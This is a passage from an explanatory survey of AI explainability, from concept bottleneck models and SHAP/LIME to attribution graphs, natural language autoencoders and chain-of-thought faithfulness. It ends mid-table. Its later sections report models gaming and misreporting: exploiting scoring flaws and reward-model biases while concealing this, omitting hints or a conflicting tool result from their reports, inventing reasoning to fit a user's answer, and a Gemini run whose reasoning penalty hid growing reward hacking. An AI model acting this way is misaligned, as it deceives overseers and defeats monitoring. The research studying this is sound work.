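Attributions are harder to use when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little to people. A concept bottleneck model addresses this by first estimating which recognisable concepts, such as yellow legs or blue wings, are present in an image, and then using only those estimates to identify the bird. The explanation is part of the model, so it does not have to be constructed afterwards. Each concept's contribution to the answer is its estimated strength multiplied by its weight for that answer.

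Early concept bottleneck models needed people to choose the concepts and label them in the training images. Later ones often used lists generated by a language model, with mixed results. Some lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the concepts from a black-box model that has already learned the task.

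Their method first uses a sparse autoencoder to split the black box's activations into features. The researchers then give GPT-4.1, a model that can interpret images, ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that do not, and it suggests a name for the feature. GPT-4.1 also marks whether the named concept is present in each of up to about 1,000 images. The researchers train the concept stage on these labels, then fit a linear classifier that relies on few concepts at a time. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in their largest experiment.

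The models were compared at a setting where, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

| Images | Black box | Best rival bottleneck | De Santis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

This clearly improves on earlier bottlenecks, but the explanations still reduce accuracy by three to seven percentage points. "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours," De Santis says in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*.

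In one of their examples, the model wrongly classified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma. The explanation showed that it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct answer. The explanation located the error in the concept stage and this but-for test confirmed it, which is more than a map of important pixels would do. Neither explains why the model detected the nests, because the concept stage is itself a black box.

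A concept can also carry information that its name does not suggest, which is called leakage. De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier method that labelled each concept only on images of the classes assigned to it. When they replaced its concepts with random words, the method still came close to the black box's accuracy while using one or two of the words per prediction. If a label appears only on pictures of one bird, the model can learn to recognise the bird whatever the label says. Restricting each decision to a few concepts reduces leakage but does not remove it. *AnyBottle* (2026) aims for a smaller vocabulary by adding one concept at a time, each chosen to correct the bottleneck's current mistakes. It uses fewer concepts for easy images than for hard ones and stays close to the black box's accuracy.

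### What researchers have used on connected devices

Research on explaining IoT systems has relied mostly on two of these methods, SHAP and LIME. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (Kök, Okay and colleagues, 2022) tabulates 37 studies in areas from farming to network security. Thirteen use SHAP or another Shapley method and eight use LIME. One study uses both, so 20 of the 37 use at least one of the two approaches. Five use class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image or signal that influenced a network, and two of those five also use SHAP or LIME. Counterfactuals are rare among the 37 studies.

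The studies mostly use existing data, such as bearing vibrations, credit records and network traffic. One uses screenshots of the game *Ms. Pac-Man*. *Explainable AI in IoT* (2025), a later survey, finds that SHAP and LIME still dominate, particularly in systems that detect intruders on a network. Researchers often test these systems on standard collections of recorded attacks, and one system reached 99.53% accuracy. That figure measures how often the detector was right about an attack, not whether SHAP correctly explained its decisions. Kök and colleagues complain that most explanation methods come with no expected error rate, and that researchers have no agreed measure of an explanation's accuracy or completeness.

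The other recurring complaint is that these methods are slow. According to Karras and colleagues, Kernel SHAP needs thousands of model runs per explanation, which rules it out for immediate use on small devices. If a device takes 20 milliseconds to run its model once, 2,000 runs take 40 seconds. LIME's running time also depends on the model. In 2016, an explanation based on 5,000 variations took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. The pump alarm would be quick to explain, since it has only four combinations to try.

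Karras and colleagues find that researchers often apply demanding methods to small devices without accounting for the time, memory or energy they need. Jagatheesaperumal, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI over the Internet of Things (IoT)*, had already blamed limited resources for the slow uptake of explanation in connected devices. Vermesan, Piuri and colleagues, in *Explainability and Interpretability Concepts for Edge AI Systems*, add that the field lacks benchmarks for comparing the options. Karras and colleagues propose keeping only the highest-scoring inputs when memory is short, but their formula starts from the full set of scores, so it would not by itself avoid the work of calculating them. *Explainable AI in IoT* suggests running LIME on the device for immediate alerts and SHAP in the cloud for a broader view, though the cloud step needs a working connection.

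Some systems look for faulty sensors directly. XAI-LCS, described in the same survey, trains a model to recognise drift and other faults in cheap sensors, and uses SHAP to show which readings led to each warning. A report might read that sensor 3 deviates by 2.5 °C, with a SHAP score of 0.92. This is closer to a diagnosis than the pump alarm, because the model directly predicts that a sensor is faulty. But the system has trouble distinguishing a faulty sensor from a real change in the environment, and the SHAP score does not show which of the two caused the warning.

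Hussain and Perera (2021), in *Explainable sensor data-driven anomaly detection in Internet of Things systems*, combine attribution with historical logs. To explain a neural network that detects anomalies in an industrial process, their system fits two simpler models to it. A dashboard presents the explanation and the logs together for users with different backgrounds. In the pump example, logs can help distinguish real vibration from a stuck sensor, which the attribution alone could not do, because real vibration fluctuates from minute to minute while a stuck sensor repeats the same value.

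## Do these explanations help anyone find an error?

The engineer at the pump can calculate a SHAP score in moments, but it is useful to her only if it reflects what the model did and she can use it to find the fault. Researchers can test both conditions by planting a fault, so that they know the right answer in advance. Most of these tests date from 2018 to 2022. In general, explanations helped people who already suspected the right fault and did little for others.

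### Maps that survive the loss of the model

If an engineer replaces a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, a faithful explanation of its output should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. They randomised networks layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original.

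Plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of the network, changed when the researchers altered the network's weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map regardless of how the weights were altered. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

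With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost its correlation with the original almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which keeps the shapes of the input image in the map. An engineer who judged by eye could mistake a randomised network's map for a working one's.

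In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Passing these tests doesn't prove a method right, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Researchers also dispute how much a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier, whose maps changed substantially.

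### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers. For one fault, they trained a network on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and it scored 97% on pictures of the backgrounds alone.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

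| Planted fault | What the maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| The background gives away the label | Most methods highlighted the background | Had doubts, but some still recommended the model |
| 10% of training labels are wrong | Nearly the same map as with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its answers |
| Some weights are accidentally reset | No change with several methods | Rejected the model because of its answers |
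| The inputs are unlike the training data | Sometimes similar to the map from a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its answers |

The maps did best on the background fault. The researchers compared them with an ideal map in which only the background counted, on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Even so, testers who saw integrated gradients gave the sound model and the one with the shortcut the same median rating, 3. With plain gradients, the median was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the one with the shortcut.

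For the other faults, the testers mainly noticed that the answers were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest this may be because most people know something about dogs. Someone who can't tell a healthy bearing from a failing one by its readings couldn't spot wrong answers this way.

The background experiment also made the fault fairly easy to recognise. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help users who don't know what to look for. In one experiment, a hospital's tag was added to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and a network meant to estimate bone age learned to rely on it. Maps of tagged X-rays highlighted the tag. But an engineer who didn't suspect the tag might only look at X-rays without one, and maps of those X-rays did not clearly show that anything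 was wrong.

The maps also produced false alarms. When the researchers added tags to photographs of dogs, the maps highlighted the tag even for a network that did not rely on it. Similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.71–0.88 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.73–0.81 for the one that did not. A bright patch over a suspicious object is therefore weak evidence that the model used that object. A third kind of signal, a slight blur in the background, was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

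In the 2022 study, 200 people also rated models on the same five-point scale. Without explanations, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4. It fell to 3 when people saw saliency maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as a hospital tag, affects the answer. The drop from 4 to 3 suggests that saliency maps made people more cautious, but a middle rating would not necessarily stop a release.

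Contrary to more pessimistic studies, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods can detect an unknown shortcut. It compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. If the explanations differ, they contain useful information, but an engineer with a suspect model seldom has a version without the shortcut to compare it with.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that a fault planted for such a test should resemble a natural one, and that whether people find it depends on which examples they see. If a network fails only on freezing weekends, an engineer who looks at ten explanations from ordinary winter evenings may learn nothing about the failure.

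### When two methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same output, hoping they will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all compared methods by which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input raised or lowered the output. They thought it pointless to compare the raw scores because different methods measure different things.

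Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k.

Suppose one method ranks the inputs to the heating forecast as indoor temperature, hour, weekday, and another ranks them as outdoor temperature, weekday, hour. Two of the three inputs match, so agreement is 2/3. Under a stricter measure that counts only inputs in the same position, agreement is zero.

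The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the segments of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001.

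Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things, as gradients and Shapley values did for the pump alarm. The disagreement becomes a problem when an engineer needs one answer and doesn't know which method suits her question.

Many practitioners seem to lack a reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, about a third of their reasons for choosing a side concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way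 of settling them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would reduce confusion for engineers, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Testing the methods first is more direct. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tested methods on a model with a planted shortcut, and a variant of integrated gradients scored higher for faithfulness than the standard version.

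### A model built to pass inspection

The altered inputs on which LIME and Kernel SHAP run a model are often unrealistic, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a disguised model e out of two others:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased model that the developer wants to use, and ψ is a harmless one. A third model, trained to tell real records from altered ones, selects which one produces the output. Real people therefore receive the biased decisions, while the explanation method gets most of its outputs from the harmless model.

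In the main demonstration, the biased model labelled defendants as high-risk purely because they were African-American. After the attack, LIME ranked an invented, irrelevant input as the most important for every defendant in the test data. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack still stopped it from ranking race first in 84% of cases. Similar attacks worked on data about crime in US communities and on German loan applications, where the model discriminated by gender.

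The disguise had weaknesses. The version that fooled SHAP matched the biased model's decisions for only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an inspector who uses a second method without warning may catch the deception. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to protect both methods from the attack.

An investigator with records of the model's real decisions could find this bias by comparing the outcomes for defendants of different races, without explaining any of the decisions. This works because the disguised model has to discriminate on real cases to be of any use to its owner. Similarly, if a supplier offers access to a model after an accident, running it on Sunday's logged readings is safer than relying on an explanation method that makes up its own readings.

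### What an attribution cannot settle

Even when a model isn't designed to mislead and an attribution is calculated correctly, an engineer may still have to guess how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, as they did for the pump alarm. It is linear if, whenever a model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

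Suppose that a pump model uses only the bearing's temperature. The baseline is 40 °C, the actual reading is 80 °C, and the engineer wants to know whether cooling the bearing by 5 °C would lower the alarm score. With one input, completeness fixes the attribution as the score at 80 °C minus the score at 40 °C. Here are four models she might have:

| Model | Score at 40 °C | Score at 75 °C | Score at 80 °C | Score at 85 °C | Attribution |
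|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

Temperature has an attribution of 0.8 in models A, B and C, but cooling the bearing lowers the score in A, raises it in B and doesn't change it in C. Model D behaves exactly like A between 75 °C and 85 °C, yet its temperature attribution is zero. The attribution depends on what the model does at 40 °C, which is irrelevant to the engineer's question. Because the attribution method is linear, the same problem can arise in models with many inputs, since a model can contain a function like these for each input.

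The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

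Suppose that the engineer uses some rule to decide, from the attribution alone, between two possible behaviours near 80 °C, such as "rising" and "falling". Call specificity the chance that she accepts the first when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that she rejects it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever her rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based only on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

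The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might still work for models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

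A fair defence of SHAP is that it was not designed to answer these questions. The 0.8 in the example correctly measures how much higher model A's score is at 80 °C than at 40 °C. But this defence does not justify the common habit of reading a high attribution as a sign that turning the input down would help. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

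The theorem doesn't rule out other ways of answering the engineer's question. Gradients are reliable if the change is small enough. She can also run the model at 75 °C and look at the score, though she would need many more runs to test changes to many inputs together. For ten inputs, and a model whose output can't change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. On a device that takes 20 milliseconds per run, that is less than seven minutes, which is slow for a live alarm but practical for an investigation.

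*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which is that scores for individual inputs fail even on very simple functions if the inputs in a single group are correlated. It finds that scores for whole groups can work. For the pump alarm, that would mean giving the combination of heat and vibration its own score.

### Experiments with people

Even a correct explanation helps only if its reader understands it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a readable model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and five used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked questions that pointed towards them.

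| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data and possibly out of date | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The replaced ages in the census data are like missing sensor readings that a gateway has filled in with an average. They produced a visible spike in the predictions at age 38, but most participants missed the problem even though the researchers asked each of them how age related to income. Nearly all participants identified a different problem, which they could work out from the date of the data without a chart. The study had no group without explanation tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped, only that they often weren't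 enough.

A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists helps explain why. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. They leaned towards releasing the model even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models, whose calculations people can see, avoid this problem. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and with its formula either shown or hidden, while the fifth had no model. The four groups with a model saw the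 same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between them came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes.

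This probably happened because the formula distracted people from the apartment. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the disadvantage almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected more mistakes when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model's. Both changes would be easy to copy in a control room. A warning about an unusual reading might help a heating operator more than the full formula behind the forecast.

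These participants were members of the public making a series of quick estimates, whereas the doctors who questioned the pneumonia model's rule about asthma had medical knowledge and time to study it. The experiments are therefore evidence against showing every user a formula, but much weaker evidence against giving one to an expert investigator.

Explanations can also make people agree with an AI when it is wrong. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70% of the time, any explanation that persuades the person to follow the AI more often will raise accuracy, even an empty one. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. In their own study, they used an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged the tone of product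 reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance test.

Working with the AI improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This is hard to reconcile with DARPA's finding that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, though differences in task difficulty may explain part of the conflict.

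A later review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), supports the more sceptical finding. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference to this result. Most of these experiments involved people making decisions with a working system rather than investigating a past failure, and they predate the language models that people now consult.

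### Faults that explanations did expose

The best-known success comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of each image had influenced its prediction. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

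This result is compatible with the later failures. Snow is familiar and visible across much of the picture, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without an explanation.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) offers stronger evidence, because nobody had planted the fault the researchers found. They studied a classifier trained on a widely used collection of photographs. Its maps for horses highlighted the bottom corner of some pictures, where a line of text named the source. Many of the horse pictures carried this text. When the researchers removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier identified the car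 as a horse.

The researchers got a new idea from the map and confirmed it with the but-for test on the car. They could recognise the clue because a line of text obviously has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a horse. But nothing looks odd about an attribution that gives most of the credit for Sunday's forecast to an indoor reading of 24 °C, because that is an ordinary temperature and a heating model is supposed to use indoor readings.

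## Can a language model's internals or its written reasoning show why it failed?

Suppose the office building's supplier replaces the heating network with a language model. Every ten minutes the model receives the temperatures, the weather forecast and the caretaker's notes, writes out some reasoning and decides whether to close the valve. If the pipes freeze again, an investigator can read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, which the old network never produced. She can also examine the model's activations. The old network had activations too, but a language model's activations often correspond to things people have names for, such as a city, a language or a user's mistake, because the model learns from human writing.

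### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition prevents the investigator from reading activations unit by unit, because many features share each unit. Sparse autoencoders try to separate the features again. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* traces them to two teams working in 2023, one at Anthropic and one at the company Conjecture. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₙ, none of them negative. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as

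ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

The earlier example of three features sharing two units shows why the second term helps. When the first two features were both present, the activations were (1/2, √3/2), and measuring each direction separately gave each feature half its true strength. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild those activations exactly, but so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The penalty is lower for the first set, which is the correct one.

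The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and suggests a label. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. When its researchers increased the feature's strength, the bridge appeared in almost every answer the model gave.

A feature can have a convincing label and still not be useful. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering a language model towards a chosen concept and found that simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt, did better than sparse autoencoders. Another paper has since replied that sparse autoencoders can beat simple methods at this task. Consistent with *AxBench*, DeepMind got disappointing results from classifiers built on these features. A more serious problem for anyone investigating a failure is that a sparse autoencoder mostly learns features for things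 that are common in its own training data, and the cause of the failure may be rare.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows what a model represented while it worked, but not what it did with it. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace the route from a prompt to one particular answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built them for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in five steps:

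1. Train a replacement for part of the network, in which 30 million features do the work of the original units.
2. For the prompt under study, add an "error node" wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the explanation leaves out.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature pushes later features and the answer up or down, and discard the weak links.
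4. Group features with related meanings by hand, and label the groups.
5. Suppress or swap a group in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The fifth step is needed because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is a but-for test of the intermediate step, "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

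Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate a misleading answer from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct result was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

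In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. The final answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result. The user got the right number because the earlier result was correct. A heating model that relied more on its own wrong estimate than on a correct sensor reading would get the wrong number, and its report would not show the conflict.

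Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another. An investigator can't choose which failure to explain, so a method that works on about a quarter of prompts will often not help her.

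### Natural language autoencoders

Both methods leave someone to interpret and label features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained a language model to describe activations in sentences. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives the activations at one word and writes a description of them. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. The training signal is the average error of this round trip,

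L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns to turn those descriptions back into the original activations. A description that omits something important should produce a worse copy. The researchers score the copy by the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 is a perfect copy. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

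This signal does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into nonsense while the score kept rising, so the researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

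The method helped researchers find the root cause of one real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

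They also tested the method on a planted fault, in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to find the single objective behind the odd behaviour.

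According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that had the new tool but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the tool found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected this habit to the others.

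This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had also extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the scheme had undervalued it. That change may be fair, but it favours the new tool. When the agents could search the documents used to plant the motive, they did well and the autoencoder added nothing.

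The descriptions often contain invented material. For a poem about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than specific details, as were statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They could check these statements against the text that the model had received, but nobody can check statements about the model's reasoning this way. In the arithmetic case, the descriptions referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive, though another reader might take the same words as evidence of such a plan.

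The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for every token it explains, which makes it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent can produce that much in one task, so the investigator has to guess which parts to examine.

Simpler tools can cover more text. The Jacobian lens uses a single table of numbers for each layer to translate activations into the concepts they represent. Each table is an average, over many passages, of how small changes in the layer's activations affect the model's later calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards groups of activations that give poor readings. This version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they present the work as preliminary.

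### What models leave out of their written reasoning

A chain of thought takes no special tools to read, but it may omit what changed the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave an odd number until they added a line to its instructions saying that even numbers would earn a reward. It then gave an even number almost every time and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and used the reconstructor to make the matching change to the model's activations, odd answers became much more common. The effect depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

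Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring made cheating easy. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

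Written reasoning can also contain steps invented to fit a conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. Checking the multiplication would have revealed no mistake, but the attribution graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer.

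These results show that an investigator can't rule out a possible cause just because it is missing from the chain of thought. Even if the top-floor sensor never appears in the heating model's reasoning on Sunday, its false 24 °C reading could still have determined the model's decision.

However, most of these experiments used influences that a model could follow without working anything out. Copying a professor's answer takes no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder to use, so that the models had to do some calculation to benefit from them, and the models then wrote that calculation down. These researchers belong to Google DeepMind's safety team. Shah and Farquhar (2026), from the same team, write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July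 2026)* that its work "meaningfully moved the field away" from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can make a chain of thought less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run that penalized the model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, not just its work. The run did not contribute to any released model.

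According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related language became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

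If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. An engineer who judged the run by how often the model wrote about shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was going away. In a similar run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

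OpenAI had reported the same effect in 2025. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The value of a chain of thought to an investigator therefore depends on how the supplier trained the model, which she usually can't find out from the transcript.

The published figures vary so much that no single one is a safe guide to how often models mention what influenced them:

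| Source | Model | Influence | How often the model mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
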